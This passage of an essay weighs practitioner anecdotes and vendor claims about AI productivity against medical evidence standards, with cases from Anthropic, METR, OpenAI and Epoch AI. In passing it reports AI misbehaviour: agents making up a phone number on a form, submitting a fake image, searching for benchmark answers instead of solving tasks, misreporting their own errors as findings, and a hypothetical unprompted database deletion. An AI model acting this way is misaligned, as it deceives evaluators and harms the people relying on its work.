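4. Nothing else could have caused it.

Here is how three kinds of claim do:

| Premise | Riemann hypothesis proved | A week's task done in an hour | A 30% speed-up |
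|---|---|---|---|
| Stable background | Yes | Only with records of similar jobs | No |
| Short delay | Yes, against 167 years | Yes | Usually not |
| Larger than plausible bias | Yes | Depends on the estimate of a week | No |
| No other cause | Yes, if the claim is that AI was needed | Depends on preparation and help | No |

Mathematicians had tried and failed for more than 160 years to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859 (Yates, 2026, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*). Suppose Alpöge's work with Claude took six months. The 167 years from 1859 to 2026 contain 334 such periods, so the calculation used for the bead gives a rate ratio of 1 ÷ (0.5/334), or 668. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof, so the outcome isn't a matter of opinion either.

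The background was less stable than in the case of the stuck bead, though. Torres cites the number theorist Filippo Nuccio, who told Quanta that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. Earlier mathematicians therefore lacked many of the tools it uses. Counting only those 50 years reduces the ratio to 200 and makes the chance of a coincidence about 1 in 100, at the limit of Glasziou's rule. Old problems are also sometimes solved without AI, as Fermat's Last Theorem was in the 1990s after more than 350 years.

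But the proof itself is evidence of the cause, much like the kidney stone made of triamterene. Alpöge said written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. A person would have had to write about 1,400 pages a day to produce that in six months. The length doesn't show who had the ideas, but expert mathematicians had been working on the problem all along, so expertise alone doesn't explain why it was solved now. The case therefore passes if the claim is only that AI was needed.

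An engineer who says that an agent did a week's work in an hour is claiming a ratio of 40, which is well above 10, and the delay is short too. The weak premise is the estimate of a week, because nobody watched the job take that long without the agent. If the engineer could have done it by hand in two days, and spent three hours preparing and checking in addition to the agent's hour, the ratio falls to 16 hours ÷ 4 hours, or 4. That could still be a real gain, but errors in the estimate now matter as much as the gain itself.

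Better records can make this claim more convincing. If the engineer had logged ten similar jobs at 35 to 45 hours each, and this one took four hours including all the checking, the ratio would be about 10 and the background would be nearly as stable as a birthmark. A rechallenge is also much easier with software than with patients. The engineer can restore the code to its state before the job, run the agent again, and then try an older agent or an ordinary script. If only the new agent finishes, that is good evidence that the preparation wasn't the cause.

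A reported 30% speed-up needs a controlled study, even if the person reporting it is careful and honest. Working 1.3 times as fast is far below even GRADE's lower threshold for a large effect, and bias can be larger than this. In METR's early-2025 trial, developers underestimated their working time with AI by a factor of about 1.5, and an error of that size could make a slowdown look like a 30% gain. Output also varies from week to week, and over the months it takes to notice a 30% change, people learn the code and projects get easier or harder. The speed-up is also a subjective outcome, reported by someone who knows they used AI.

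A report of failure can pass the same test. Suppose a database has sat untouched for three years, an agent runs a delete command, and the data are gone a second later. If the log shows that the agent chose the command and nobody told it to, no trial is needed to establish what happened. But one case doesn't show how often this happens or whether AI has made such losses more common. Guyatt and colleagues describe a study of more than 97,000 people who had a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera, in which 0.85 per thousand had a perforated bowel. The study needed no control group because perforations are very rare in people who haven't had the examination. A count of deletions across all of an agent's jobs would likewise give its deletion rate. But engineers delete databases too, so a company that wants to know whether agents have made deletions more common has to compare that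 rate with the rate without agents.

Complaints that an agent has "got worse" are harder to judge because they describe a vague, gradual change, like the side effects that Venning thought needed more evidence. The complaints about Claude Code in early 2026 and the report linking the pill to heart attacks were both right, but neither was convincing enough to settle the matter at the time.

### A huge effect beside a small average

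One objection to relying on striking cases is that people choose which ones to report. Suppose a team has 100 jobs that would take 10 hours each. An agent does one of them in 15 minutes, 40 times as fast, and makes no difference to the other 99. The team saves less than 10 hours out of 1,000, or about 1%, but it will report the job that was done 40 times as fast.

Medicine has this problem even with proper studies. *Design and analysis of randomized clinical trials requiring prolonged observation*, a 1976 guide to running trials, warns that the first few published studies will almost always overestimate the benefit of a new treatment, even if the treatment works. *Replication Validity of Initial Association Studies* looked at 256 early findings that later, pooled research confirmed. In 59% of them, the original study overstated the effect by more than half. A story that someone posts because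 it is amazing probably exaggerates more than these confirmed findings did.

The direction of an early result is much more reliable than its size. *How Often Does an Individual Trial Agree with Its Corresponding Meta-Analysis?* reviewed 647 sets of trials and found that a statistically significant first trial almost always pointed the same way as the pooled result. Pooled results normally include the first trial, which makes agreement more likely. These trials also had control groups, so the finding doesn't carry over to anecdotes.

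Defenders of the signal-to-noise rule can accept most of this, because the rule only concerns whether the treatment caused the effect. Glasziou and colleagues acknowledge that the ratio of 1,440 is probably too high, since people report successes and not failures. They looked for a series of cases and found one in which the mother's kiss worked for 15 of 19 children. The single case gave good reason to think that blowing had moved the bead, but only the series showed that the technique fails about a fifth of the time. Similarly, the team's one fast job gives good reason to think that AI sped up that job, but only a record of other jobs would show how often it fails to help.

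A small average can mislead people too. When doctors began using sulphonamides, an early class of antibacterial drugs, many more women survived severe infections after childbirth than past experience suggested. The drugs had no such dramatic effect in some other conditions, where it took careful trials to tell a moderate benefit from none. Averaging over all patients would have made the drugs look mediocre and hidden how much they helped these women. The team with 100 jobs should therefore find out what was special about the fast one. If the agent does the next ten jobs of that type just as quickly, the team has found work worth giving it, even though the average gain over all jobs is still close to zero.

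## Claims by companies that sell AI

The company that sells the agent could also advertise the 40-fold speed-up from the team's one fast job and leave out the other 99 jobs, without saying anything false.

Vendors can also choose whose results to report. In November 2025, the LessWrong user wunan quoted a thread about Anthropic's latest figures for power users, whose self-reported gains had a median of two times and a mean above three. People tend to use a tool heavily because it suits their work, so those figures are a poor guide to everyone else's gains.

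A vendor can also choose which measures to report. Suppose it tracks 20 unrelated measures of productivity, and its new model improves none of them. If each has a 5% chance of looking better by luck, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. If the vendor checks again every quarter and publishes only apparent improvements, it has a 98% chance of finding at least one to publish within a year.

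Withholding results is the hardest of these choices to detect, because outsiders don't know how many internal measures an AI company keeps. The suspicious buyer in Milgrom's model can notice an omission because he knows how many facts the salesman has.

Companies sometimes withhold information that would make their AI look more capable. In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. METR read a private version. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the private version gave a central estimate just below two and described it as more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. A doubling would matter for the early-warning threshold in Anthropic's safety rules, so the company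 had a reason to report a figure below two.

### Eight times as much code

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an essay on how AI is speeding up the company's own work, opens with the claim that Anthropic engineers ship on average eight times as much code per quarter as they did "from 2021-2025". Further down, the essay compares the "typical engineer" in the second quarter of 2026 with the same engineer in 2024.

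The claims that output per engineer is eight times the 2024 level and eight times the average for 2021 to 2025 can't both be exactly right. Output per engineer was flat until 2024 and rose during 2025, so the average is higher than the 2024 level. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, says the multiple is total code per contributor in the second quarter of 2026 divided by the same figure for 2021 to 2024.

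That makes it a mean, which may not describe a typical engineer. Suppose ten engineers used to write 100 lines a day each. Now nine of them write 300, and the tenth, who runs many agents, writes 5,300. The mean has risen eightfold, but the typical engineer writes three times as much as before.

Anthropic warns in the same essay that lines of code measure quantity rather than quality, and that the figure of eight is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". It also reports that human code review has become a bottleneck, as it did at the firms Chen and Stratton studied.

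### What eight times the code implies for research

Kwa tried to work out how much more research Anthropic's staff would be doing if the figure were taken at face value. He uses a Cobb–Douglas production function, a standard formula in economics for output that needs more than one input:

research output = (code)^β × (everything else)^(1 − β)

Here β is the share of their time that researchers spent coding before AI, and "everything else" includes thinking, planning and talking to colleagues. If AI multiplies the amount of code by *M* and leaves everything else unchanged, research output rises by a factor of

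*U* = *M*^β.

With *M* = 8 and β = 0.5, *U* is the square root of 8, or 2.83. AI would then be as useful to the researchers as working 2.83 times as fast at everything they do.

The calculation rests on four assumptions:

- A line of code is worth as much now as it was before AI.
- Researchers used to spend half their time coding.
- AI doesn't speed up any of their other work.
- They divide their time in the way that produces the most research.

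The second is a rough median of what people told Kwa they found reasonable, and the result depends heavily on it. The formula gives 1.9 if coding took 30% of the time and 4.3 if it took 70%. The result depends surprisingly little on how easily extra code can make up for a shortage of other work. When Kwa varied this assumption over a wide range, the answer stayed between 2.75 and 2.91. This is partly luck, because the assumption's effect nearly vanishes when *M* is close to *e*², about 7.4.

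The first assumption is the most doubtful. In METR's early-2025 trial, developers wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines per finished job when they could use AI. If Anthropic's staff now write 1.83 times as many lines per job, about the middle of that range, the eightfold increase shrinks to 4.4 and *U* to 2.1. Staff may also be writing code they would never have bothered to write by hand. Kwa allows for such problems and estimates about 2.5. He thinks a figure below two is unlikely, partly because AI probably also helps with other work.

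Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree. Nate Rush finds a doubling plausible but thinks Kwa relies too heavily on a single metric. Rush suggests that the real increase in code might be nearer 2.5 times if AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and much of it has very little value. Kwa's formula would then give a research gain of 1.6 times. A reader can therefore accept Anthropic's figure of "eight times" and still estimate a research gain of anywhere from about 1.5 to 3 times.

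### Anthropic's staff polls

Anthropic supports the code figure with a poll of 130 employees on its research teams in March 2026. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with the new model, Mythos Preview, as they would have without any AI. Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower and cited METR's work on overestimates, but found the overall claim plausible.

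Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* objects that Anthropic had published almost nothing about how it ran the survey or what it meant by productivity. "Four times" could mean that this week's tasks would have taken four times as long without AI. It could also mean that AI is as useful as making everybody four times as fast at everything. The second claim is much bigger, because people with AI take on tasks they would otherwise have skipped. The author's guess for the second measure was about 1.55 times, with low confidence.

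Anthropic also used its staff's estimate as reassurance. In the model's safety documentation, it argued that overall AI progress would double only if the gain were roughly ten times larger than it observed. Redwood's author thinks a gain of about five times would be enough. If that is right, Anthropic was reassuring readers with a fourfold figure that, taken literally, was alarming.

METR (2026) had already reviewed an earlier staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that it provided little evidence about the level of risk. METR's objections included the small sample, the framing of the questions and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers to such questions at all.

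### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Later that year, METR examined better evidence inside the company. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff reviewed internal records and held interviews from 12 August to 29 October 2026. METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models.

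The main public measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa points out that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. It doesn't cover the choice of models or method, which is why METR's alternative analyses ranged more widely, from 1.1 to 2.9.

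When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the rise since then, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. Only the first explanation would mean that the acceleration was smaller than 1.9.

The choice of benchmark matters too. In a separate analysis of overall AI progress, Epoch AI found an acceleration on three measures but not on a fourth, which gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. The fourth had little early data, so Epoch AI could have missed a real acceleration.

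METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, AI accounts for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and without it Anthropic would still be improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power for training wasn't the cause. It is much less sure how to divide the acceleration between AI and other factors, and one researcher it interviewed thought hiring was probably the biggest.

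Anthropic's staff gave a far higher number in informal polls on the company's Slack, saying on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast. METR treated this as very loose evidence. People voted with emoji reactions, which colleagues can normally see before adding their own, so the votes may not be independent.

Ajeya Cotra, in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), thinks the staff could be about right. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and didn't see the redacted evidence. She argues that doubling the overall pace of progress requires much more than doubling researchers' labour, because progress also depends on computing power for training and experiments. Her simple model estimates the gain in labour by squaring the speed-up in research ideas. She puts that speed-up at two to three times, which gives a gain in labour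 of four to nine times, and then raises the estimate to about ten because new ideas get harder to find.

The argument is broadly sound, but squaring a number magnifies any error in it. Before her other adjustments, a speed-up of 2 becomes 4 when squared, while a speed-up of 1.4 becomes about 2. The agreement between her figure of ten and the staff's figure of twelve therefore only weakly supports either one.

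Readers can't do much better themselves because of the redactions. Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the removals made METR's work harder to check. Anthropic described them as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is believable, since a list of what speeds up Anthropic's research would be useful to its competitors. But Anthropic could give the same reason for removing something embarrassing, and an outsider couldn't tell the difference.

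Readers are still better placed here than with an ordinary vendor's claim. METR formed its conclusions after seeing the evidence, and Anthropic couldn't alter them, so readers have to trust METR's judgement rather than Anthropic's choice of facts. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work. METR also acknowledges that companies could deny it access in future if it criticises redactions. Halfway through, Anthropic dropped one planned check, on how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached any conclusion about it.

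As with Dogan's post, news coverage soon dropped the qualifications. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summarizes an Associated Press story and gives the pace as "around twice as quickly" as a year ago, without mentioning that the estimate concerns well-specified tasks.

### OpenAI's measurements of itself

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI published its own figures in *Research acceleration* and announced that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern" by that month. OpenAI had set the goal, defined what counted as an intern and done the measuring.

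OpenAI reported that its research organisation used 3.1 "agent-workdays" for every workday of human labour. Popular AI (2026) explains in *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* that this measures how long agents run. Three agents that each spend eight hours on the wrong approach add three agent-workdays to the total, even though they produce no research.

OpenAI included facts that weaken the impression. Among tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half of the successes needed at least one human intervention. Researchers were running more experiments, but they also had much more computing power. The success rates covered only tasks whose outcome OpenAI could establish, and agents may do worse on research where nobody is sure what success looks like.

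The report describes a broad impression among staff that agents were meaningfully speeding up research. A change in behaviour is more persuasive. Fewer people were coming to the sessions where teams helped researchers with broken experiments, and one team had stopped holding them. Posts to a main technical support channel had also fallen, and OpenAI knew of no other human-run channel where the questions had gone instead. Agents had probably taken over a lot of troubleshooting, though the effect on the pace of discovery is unclear.

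These researchers also use AI in amounts that hardly anyone else can. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, or about $150,000 over 250 working days. One in ten used more than $7,000 a day. Even an honest account from one of them may be a poor guide to what a programmer can do with a $20 subscription.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a second report with the same main title, followed on 18 November. It treats researchers' perspectives on AI separately from outputs such as code, experiments and benchmark scores. This is useful because people can feel faster while the company's output stays the same. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports OpenAI's position that humans are still central to AI development.

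The results varied widely with the type of work. Without help, agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of finished models. Advertisers and critics could each pick the figure that suits them, and even the 46% depends on which tasks researchers happened to give the agents.

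### Figures from Amazon and Nubank

Other companies' productivity figures often come from a seller of AI too. In August 2024 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, wrote that the company's coding assistant had cut the typical time for upgrading a Java application from 50 developer-days to a few hours. He put the total saving at 4,500 developer-years, an estimate made by Amazon, which sells the assistant.

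At 230 working days a year, 4,500 years is about a million days, or roughly 20,000 upgrades at 50 days each. The total therefore depends almost entirely on the 50-day figure. If each upgrade would have taken engineers ten days, the saving falls to about 900 years. It falls further if Amazon would otherwise have left many of the old applications alone, as companies often do when an upgrade is tedious.

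Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, says in a case study that Devin cut costs more than twentyfold when Nubank, a Brazilian digital bank, broke up a huge old data-processing program. The job involved many similar changes, which suits an agent well. Even if the figure is right, it describes one migration, and repeating it as "AI made Nubank's engineers 20 times cheaper" wrongly extends it to the whole bank.

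### Payment and sponsorship

Vendors also pay online personalities to promote AI products. American rules require people who endorse a product to disclose payment and free products, but the audience can't learn from a disclosure what the person would have said without them. If someone would praise an agent whether it was good or bad, their praise has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it isn't evidence of the agent's quality. A recording of the agent at work is still evidence, though only of the attempt they chose to show.

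A vendor can bias reports about its product even when it lets people say what they like. It can hire people who already admire the product, or give early access to reviewers whose earlier reviews were favorable. Reviewers who depend on early access then have some reason to keep their reviews favorable.

Medicine has better evidence on how much financial interests matter, because drug companies have to tell regulators about their trials. In 2008 Erick Turner and colleagues compared 74 antidepressant trials registered with the US Food and Drug Administration with what had appeared in journals. The agency considered 38 of them positive, and 37 of those were published. Of the other 36, the companies or researchers left 22 unpublished and presented 11 as if they were positive. As a result, 94% of the published trials appeared positive, while the agency judged 51% of all 74 to be positive.

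The drugs did beat placebo on average, but the effect looked about a third larger in the published trials than in the full set. Readers of the published trials therefore overestimated a real benefit, as readers of early medical findings generally do.

A Cochrane review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues (2017) found that studies sponsored by manufacturers were 27% more likely to report favourable results on whether a treatment worked. Standard checks of study quality didn't explain the difference. A sponsor can therefore influence even a carefully run study, for example by deciding beforehand what to compare its drug with. Turner's team could count the missing trials because the regulator had a list. Nobody has such a list for an AI company's internal measurements, so the bias in AI may be smaller or larger than in medicine.

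### Reasons to listen to vendors

Companies see new models months before anyone else. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that a single jump when Mythos Preview arrived could explain the public models alone. Including the unreleased models makes a lasting acceleration look more likely, and raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. A reader who ignored Anthropic's claims about itself would have learned of this evidence late.

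Companies that sell AI also have some incentives not to exaggerate. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public in November 2026, and investors like fast progress, but regulators and worried citizens may not. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that, on the same September weekend that OpenAI published its figures, its chief scientist warned of growing dangers and called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily. The warning makes it harder to dismiss the figures as simple advertising, though it doesn't prove candour, because such warnings can also make a product sound powerful.

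Some critics, including VulnCheck, Aisle and the analytics firms that warn about code review, also have something to sell. A commercial stake is a reason to check the evidence, whether it supports or disputes claims of AI capability gains.

Companies also publish results that make them look worse. Anthropic tested whether its models could choose a better next step than its researchers had at 129 moments in real sessions when the researcher had taken a detour. Another copy of Claude judged the answers and preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion 64% of the time. The essay says this wasn't a like-for-like comparison. A footnote adds that at 127 other moments, when the researcher's choice had already been strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

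Nobody has reported how often researchers take detours in ordinary work, so the figure from pooling the two sets, about 42%, isn't right either. If researchers take detours one time in ten, the figure is about 24%. The 64% appears in a chart headed "Can the model pick a better next step than the human?", and most people who see the chart won't read the eighth footnote, which has the information needed to work out how little the 64% applies to a normal day.

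## What a credible report should disclose

Anthropic at least published the figure that puts its 64% in context. People who post about their own work often leave such facts out, and readers can't recover them later. Eight disclosures would prevent most of the errors that practitioner reports cause:

| What to disclose | Error it prevents |
|---|---|
| Model, version and date | Applying the result to a different system |
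| Whether the author fixed the task in advance or chose it afterwards | Taking the best of many tasks for a typical one |
| Number of attempts, including failures | Taking a lucky success for a reliable one |
| Human hours and interventions | Crediting the AI with people's work |
| Money spent | Assuming that anyone could afford the same result |
| Who checked the result, and how | Believing in a success that never happened |
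| What the person would otherwise have done | Measuring the gain from the wrong starting point |
| Financial ties | Overlooking a reason to report selectively |

Anyone who reports a discovery should also say how they know it is new.

### How missing facts mislead

The model and date matter because results go out of date quickly. The Remote Labor Index tests models on 240 real freelance jobs in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. A model's score is the share of jobs on which human judges rate its work at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025 the best score was 2.5%. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports a score of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5.

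A credible report should disclose the model's setup and spending limit as well as its name. According to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report on the test, Fable 5 worked with a second agent that inspected its output as a demanding client would and sent it back for corrections. Fable 5 also costs more to run and could spend up to $150 on each job, compared with $50 for the other models. Its lead may partly reflect the larger budget.

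A report should also count unfinished attempts. US export controls interrupted Fable 5's test after 218 of the 240 jobs, when its success rate was 16.1%. The Center for AI Safety calculated that the rate would still be 14.6% if Fable 5 had failed all 22 remaining jobs. An engineer who abandoned a few migrations can likewise calculate a success rate that counts them as failures.

The iPhone app that Kapoor and colleagues had an agent build shows how much a report's figures depend on which hours and costs it includes. The agent took about 45 minutes to write the app and submit it to Apple, but people had first spent about eight hours setting up the computer and accounts, and had done two dry runs to find faults in the set-up. The project cost about $1,000. Building and submitting the app cost only $25, and nearly all the rest went on having the agent check, over ten days, whether Apple had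 reached a decision. "An app in 45 minutes for $25" would be accurate but would badly mislead anyone planning to build one app. Someone planning a hundred could spread the eight hours over all of them, so a report should list set-up time separately from help during the run.

Saying that work was "checked" can also mean very little. The Center for AI Safety tried replacing its human judges with AI, and 新智元 reports that the AI judges overrated GPT-5.5 nearly threefold. In one job, GPT-5.5 had submitted a fake picture of a 3D model, which a judge could detect only by opening the model file. Other problems appear only in the log. When Apple's form required a phone number, the app-building agent made one up instead of asking, and Apple approved the app. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor et al., 2026) found that some agents searched for the benchmark online instead of solving the task.

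An engineer with no record of how long a similar job took by hand should write down an estimate before the agent starts. The estimate may still be wrong, as the forecasts in METR's early-2025 trial were, but an impressive result can't inflate it later.

### Standards from medicine and AI testing

Medicine has had a standard for reports on single patients since 2013. *The CARE guidelines* (Gagnier, Kienle and colleagues, 2013) argues that case reports written without a reporting standard aren't rigorous enough to guide treatment or study design. Its 13-item checklist includes a timeline, the treatment, follow-up and outcomes, and the patient's own perspective. A case report's title must contain the words "case report" so that readers don't mistake it for a trial.

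Several of these items would suit reports about AI. Follow-up is the most useful, because a migration that looks perfect at first may produce wrong invoices at the end of the month. A comment from the colleague who has to maintain the new system would be the equivalent of the patient's perspective. But the 13 items don't include the number of other patients who had the same treatment, so a doctor could complete the whole checklist while describing the one patient in fifty who recovered. This omission matters less when the aim is to reveal early signals of benefit or harm, which is the purpose that *CARE guidelines for case reports* (2017) puts first.

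Preregistration deals with selection more directly. Before seeing any results, researchers publish what they will test and what will count as success. An engineer can do much the same with a dated message to colleagues: "Tomorrow the agent gets the billing migration. It passes if every balance matches." If the job is confidential, the engineer can publish a hash of the message and reveal the text later, as Anthropic does with its security findings. Preregistration doesn't help if someone registers twenty jobs in twenty places and reveals only the one that worked, so the messages need to be in one place where readers can count them.

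Two proposals from 2026 cover tests of AI agents. Kapoor and colleagues recommend that evaluators do six things:

- state which capability they are measuring and what a success would show
- record when, why and how people intervened
- analyse the logs and publish them
- monitor the agent while it works
- do dry runs first
- report the cost

The first recommendation is the closest to preregistration, and the reaction to Anthropic's C compiler shows why it is needed. Enthusiasts and critics were both right, but they were judging different things. Enthusiasts saw months of expert work done in days, while critics saw a compiler much worse than one a competent specialist would write.

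*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) proposes a similar minimum standard, with more detail about prompts, tools and repeated trials. Its best idea is to separate four outcomes that "finished" can mean: the agent attempted the task, completed it technically, followed the rules, and produced a result that an outsider verified. The iPhone app meets the first two. The made-up phone number casts doubt on whether the agent followed the rules. Apple's approval is a weak form of outside verification, since the reviewers let through a sound switch that did nothing.

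Neither proposal covers what a person would have done without the agent, because both are meant for testing what agents can do. A practitioner who claims to have saved time has to add this comparison.

### Between an anecdote and a trial

Epoch AI's tests on its own work show what a careful organisation can do without a trial. The first tests were in early 2026, when one researcher, Anson Ho, tried to hand over some of his tasks to AI. In *How close is AI to taking my job*, he counts a task as completed only if he would want to use the result in practice, and says he gave two rounds of comments on one task. The AI systems failed every task. One could move part of an article to another website but handled the footnotes badly. Ho gave AI a 10% chance of managing the whole transfer by the end of 2026, even very slowly, and a 50% chance by mid-2028. Because he published these forecasts, readers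 can later check his judgement as well as his results.

Epoch AI then extended the idea to the rest of its staff's work. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the October round, in which six models each attempted 11 tasks once, without human help. The tasks covered graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres, and research design. Each model had its own workspace and about as much background information as a new employee would get.

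Epoch AI scored the models' work against the criteria it would apply to an employee's. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. This doesn't mean they would save 65% of the staff's time, since they may have met the easier criteria and somebody still has to find and fix the rest. In one pilot experiment, Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. An employee who missed the mistake might have published that finding.

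Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that the November test again covered six models, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch AI's index of benchmarks, and that none met the employee standard.

These tests avoid several weaknesses of anecdotes, because Epoch AI counted the attempts, allowed no help and published the failures. But they don't measure how much faster an employee would be with the same models, and one attempt per task is weak evidence of how reliably a model can do it.

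A credible report should disclose which tasks the evaluators dropped, since that list is as important as the scores. Epoch AI dropped a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and staff now partly automate that step. Dropping such tasks keeps the test useful for finding weaknesses. But if evaluators keep removing the tasks that AI can do, "no model met our standard" could remain true for years while AI takes over more of the work.

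Even one or two runs can be worth publishing if they are clearly labeled. METR has a page of notes that it describes as rough updates and speculation. In a March 2026 note, Nikola Jurkovic gives his observations from two runs in which Claude Opus 4.6 had to recreate the video games Slay the Spire and Balatro in text-only form. The title includes the model and the number of runs, so readers should not mistake his observations for an estimate of the model's success rate.

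A recreated game is easier to check because anyone can compare it with the original. But the model may have learned a lot about a well-known game in training. Because of this concern, when Epoch AI tested how well models play Slay the Spire, it also tested them on a newer sequel. Models have less training data about a company's private billing system than about either game, so success at recreating a game may not predict success at migrating that system.

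### One report, graded twice

The engineer's original post said that an agent had finished a month's work by evening, and that nothing could have done this a year ago. Here is an invented version with all eight disclosures:

> I used the October release of the agent, with standard settings, on 17 November. I had posted the task and the test for success in our team channel the week before. I have given the agent four migrations this autumn, and it finished two, including this one. I lost about ten hours on each of the others and then did them by hand. This time I spent 12 hours preparing and three answering questions and correcting mistakes. A colleague and I spent another five on checks and repairs. She compared all 48,000 invoices with the old system and found 31 wrong. The agent cost $340. The "month" was the time our schedule allowed for the job. A similar migration took me 60 hours by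 hand last year. My employer pays for the agent, and I have no ties to its maker.

Someone reading the original post might compare a 160-hour month with an eight-hour day and infer a speedup of 20 times. The full version gives 60 hours without the agent and 20 with it, a speedup of three times. Even that leaves out the failures. Suppose every migration would take 60 hours by hand, and the other success also took 20 hours with the agent. Then

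speedup over all four jobs = (4 × 60) ÷ (2 × 20 + 2 × (10 + 60)) = 240 ÷ 180 = 1.33.

| Claim | Original post | With the eight disclosures |
|---|---|---|
| The agent finished the migration | Plausible but unchecked | Well supported, but with human help and 31 invoices to repair |
| It would finish the next one | No support | Two successes in four, with a 95% confidence interval from 7% to 93% |
| It saved a month | Little support | About 40 hours saved on this job and 15 per migration on average |
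| The saving came from the AI | Little support | Fair support, though an ordinary script might have worked after so much preparation |
| AI is getting better at such work | No support | Still no support, because nobody tried an older agent |

The engineer could still be lying or mistaken, but the colleague, the team channel or the bill could show that the longer version is false. That makes a false report riskier for its author, which raises the likelihood ratio.

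### A minimum for busy people

Half a page is a lot to ask of someone posting between meetings. If readers ignored anything shorter, busy engineers might stop posting, and vendors, who can pay people to write reports, would supply even more of the evidence. Many engineers also can't publish the logs of a billing system.

An ordinary post need only disclose the number of attempts, the amount of human help, and who checked the result and how. Often only the author knows these. Readers can usually find out the rest, at least roughly. They can guess the model from the date, look up the author's employer, estimate the cost from published prices, and ask another engineer how long such a migration takes. If the author counts every similar task they tried, it also matters less whether they chose the task in advance.

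The check is evidence that the agent did the job at all, the number of attempts gives some idea of how often it would succeed, and the amount of help shows how much of the work was the agent's.

A report can disclose all this in one sentence, such as "It finished two of four migrations; this one took 20 hours of our time, and a colleague checked every invoice." Experienced writers already disclose some of it in passing. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, shows a video the model made, quotes his prompt, and says he had early access and gave no feedback beyond that prompt. He also says the model made the video in "one shot", but people often use that phrase for a single prompt without corrections, which wouldn't rule out earlier tries with other prompts. "First try" or "best of five" would be clearer.

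Someone who posts that an agent deleted their database should disclose the same three things: how many jobs the agent had done without trouble, what access and instructions people had given it, and who has checked the log.

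## Using reports in forecasts and policy

Forecasters and officials often have to make up their minds before anybody has counted the attempts or checked the log. The argument for letting practitioner reports influence them early has three premises:

1. Practitioners notice changes in AI capability before other people do.
2. Their reports change when capability changes, and otherwise stay much the same.
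3. Waiting for trials is costly.

If all three are true, a rise in striking reports is a reason to change a forecast or policy before any trial has finished.

### How well the premises hold up

Some evidence suggests that practitioners notice changes first. Claude Code's users complained about its work before Anthropic found the faults, and staff at AI companies use new models before the public can. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and METR's team hadn't expected much acceleration either. METR then estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Mowshowitz wasn't surprised, because people inside the companies had been saying so loudly. The gap between the forecasts may be smaller than it looks, since Bot Mutiny reports that a figure near 1.3 wouldn't have surprised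 METR.

But people in the middle of a change can also miss it. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares successive versions of the prospectus for Anthropic's share sale. In the 2 November version, the company, whose staff had been using the models all along, added that it had in the past failed to identify a significant acceleration in its own development until afterwards.

Practitioners see their own work, not the company's overall pace. Brinsa recounts that a researcher told METR that staff now test far more ideas with AI's help, including some they would once have skipped because the coding alone took a day or two. The researcher would easily notice that change, but nobody can tell from their own work alone whether the extra experiments produce better models sooner. Reports are therefore more useful as early news of what people can now do than as a measure of how fast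 a field is moving.

The claim that reports follow capability is the weakest of the three. The number of posts can rise tenfold because an unchanged agent has more users and posting has become fashionable. Reports can also fall while capability rises. In Atlassian's survey, the share of developers who reported large time savings fell in a year when models improved. The insiders Mowshowitz mentions raise the same problem. Someone who says every year that progress is speeding up will be right when it does, but their statement is weak evidence unless they would have said something different in a slower year.

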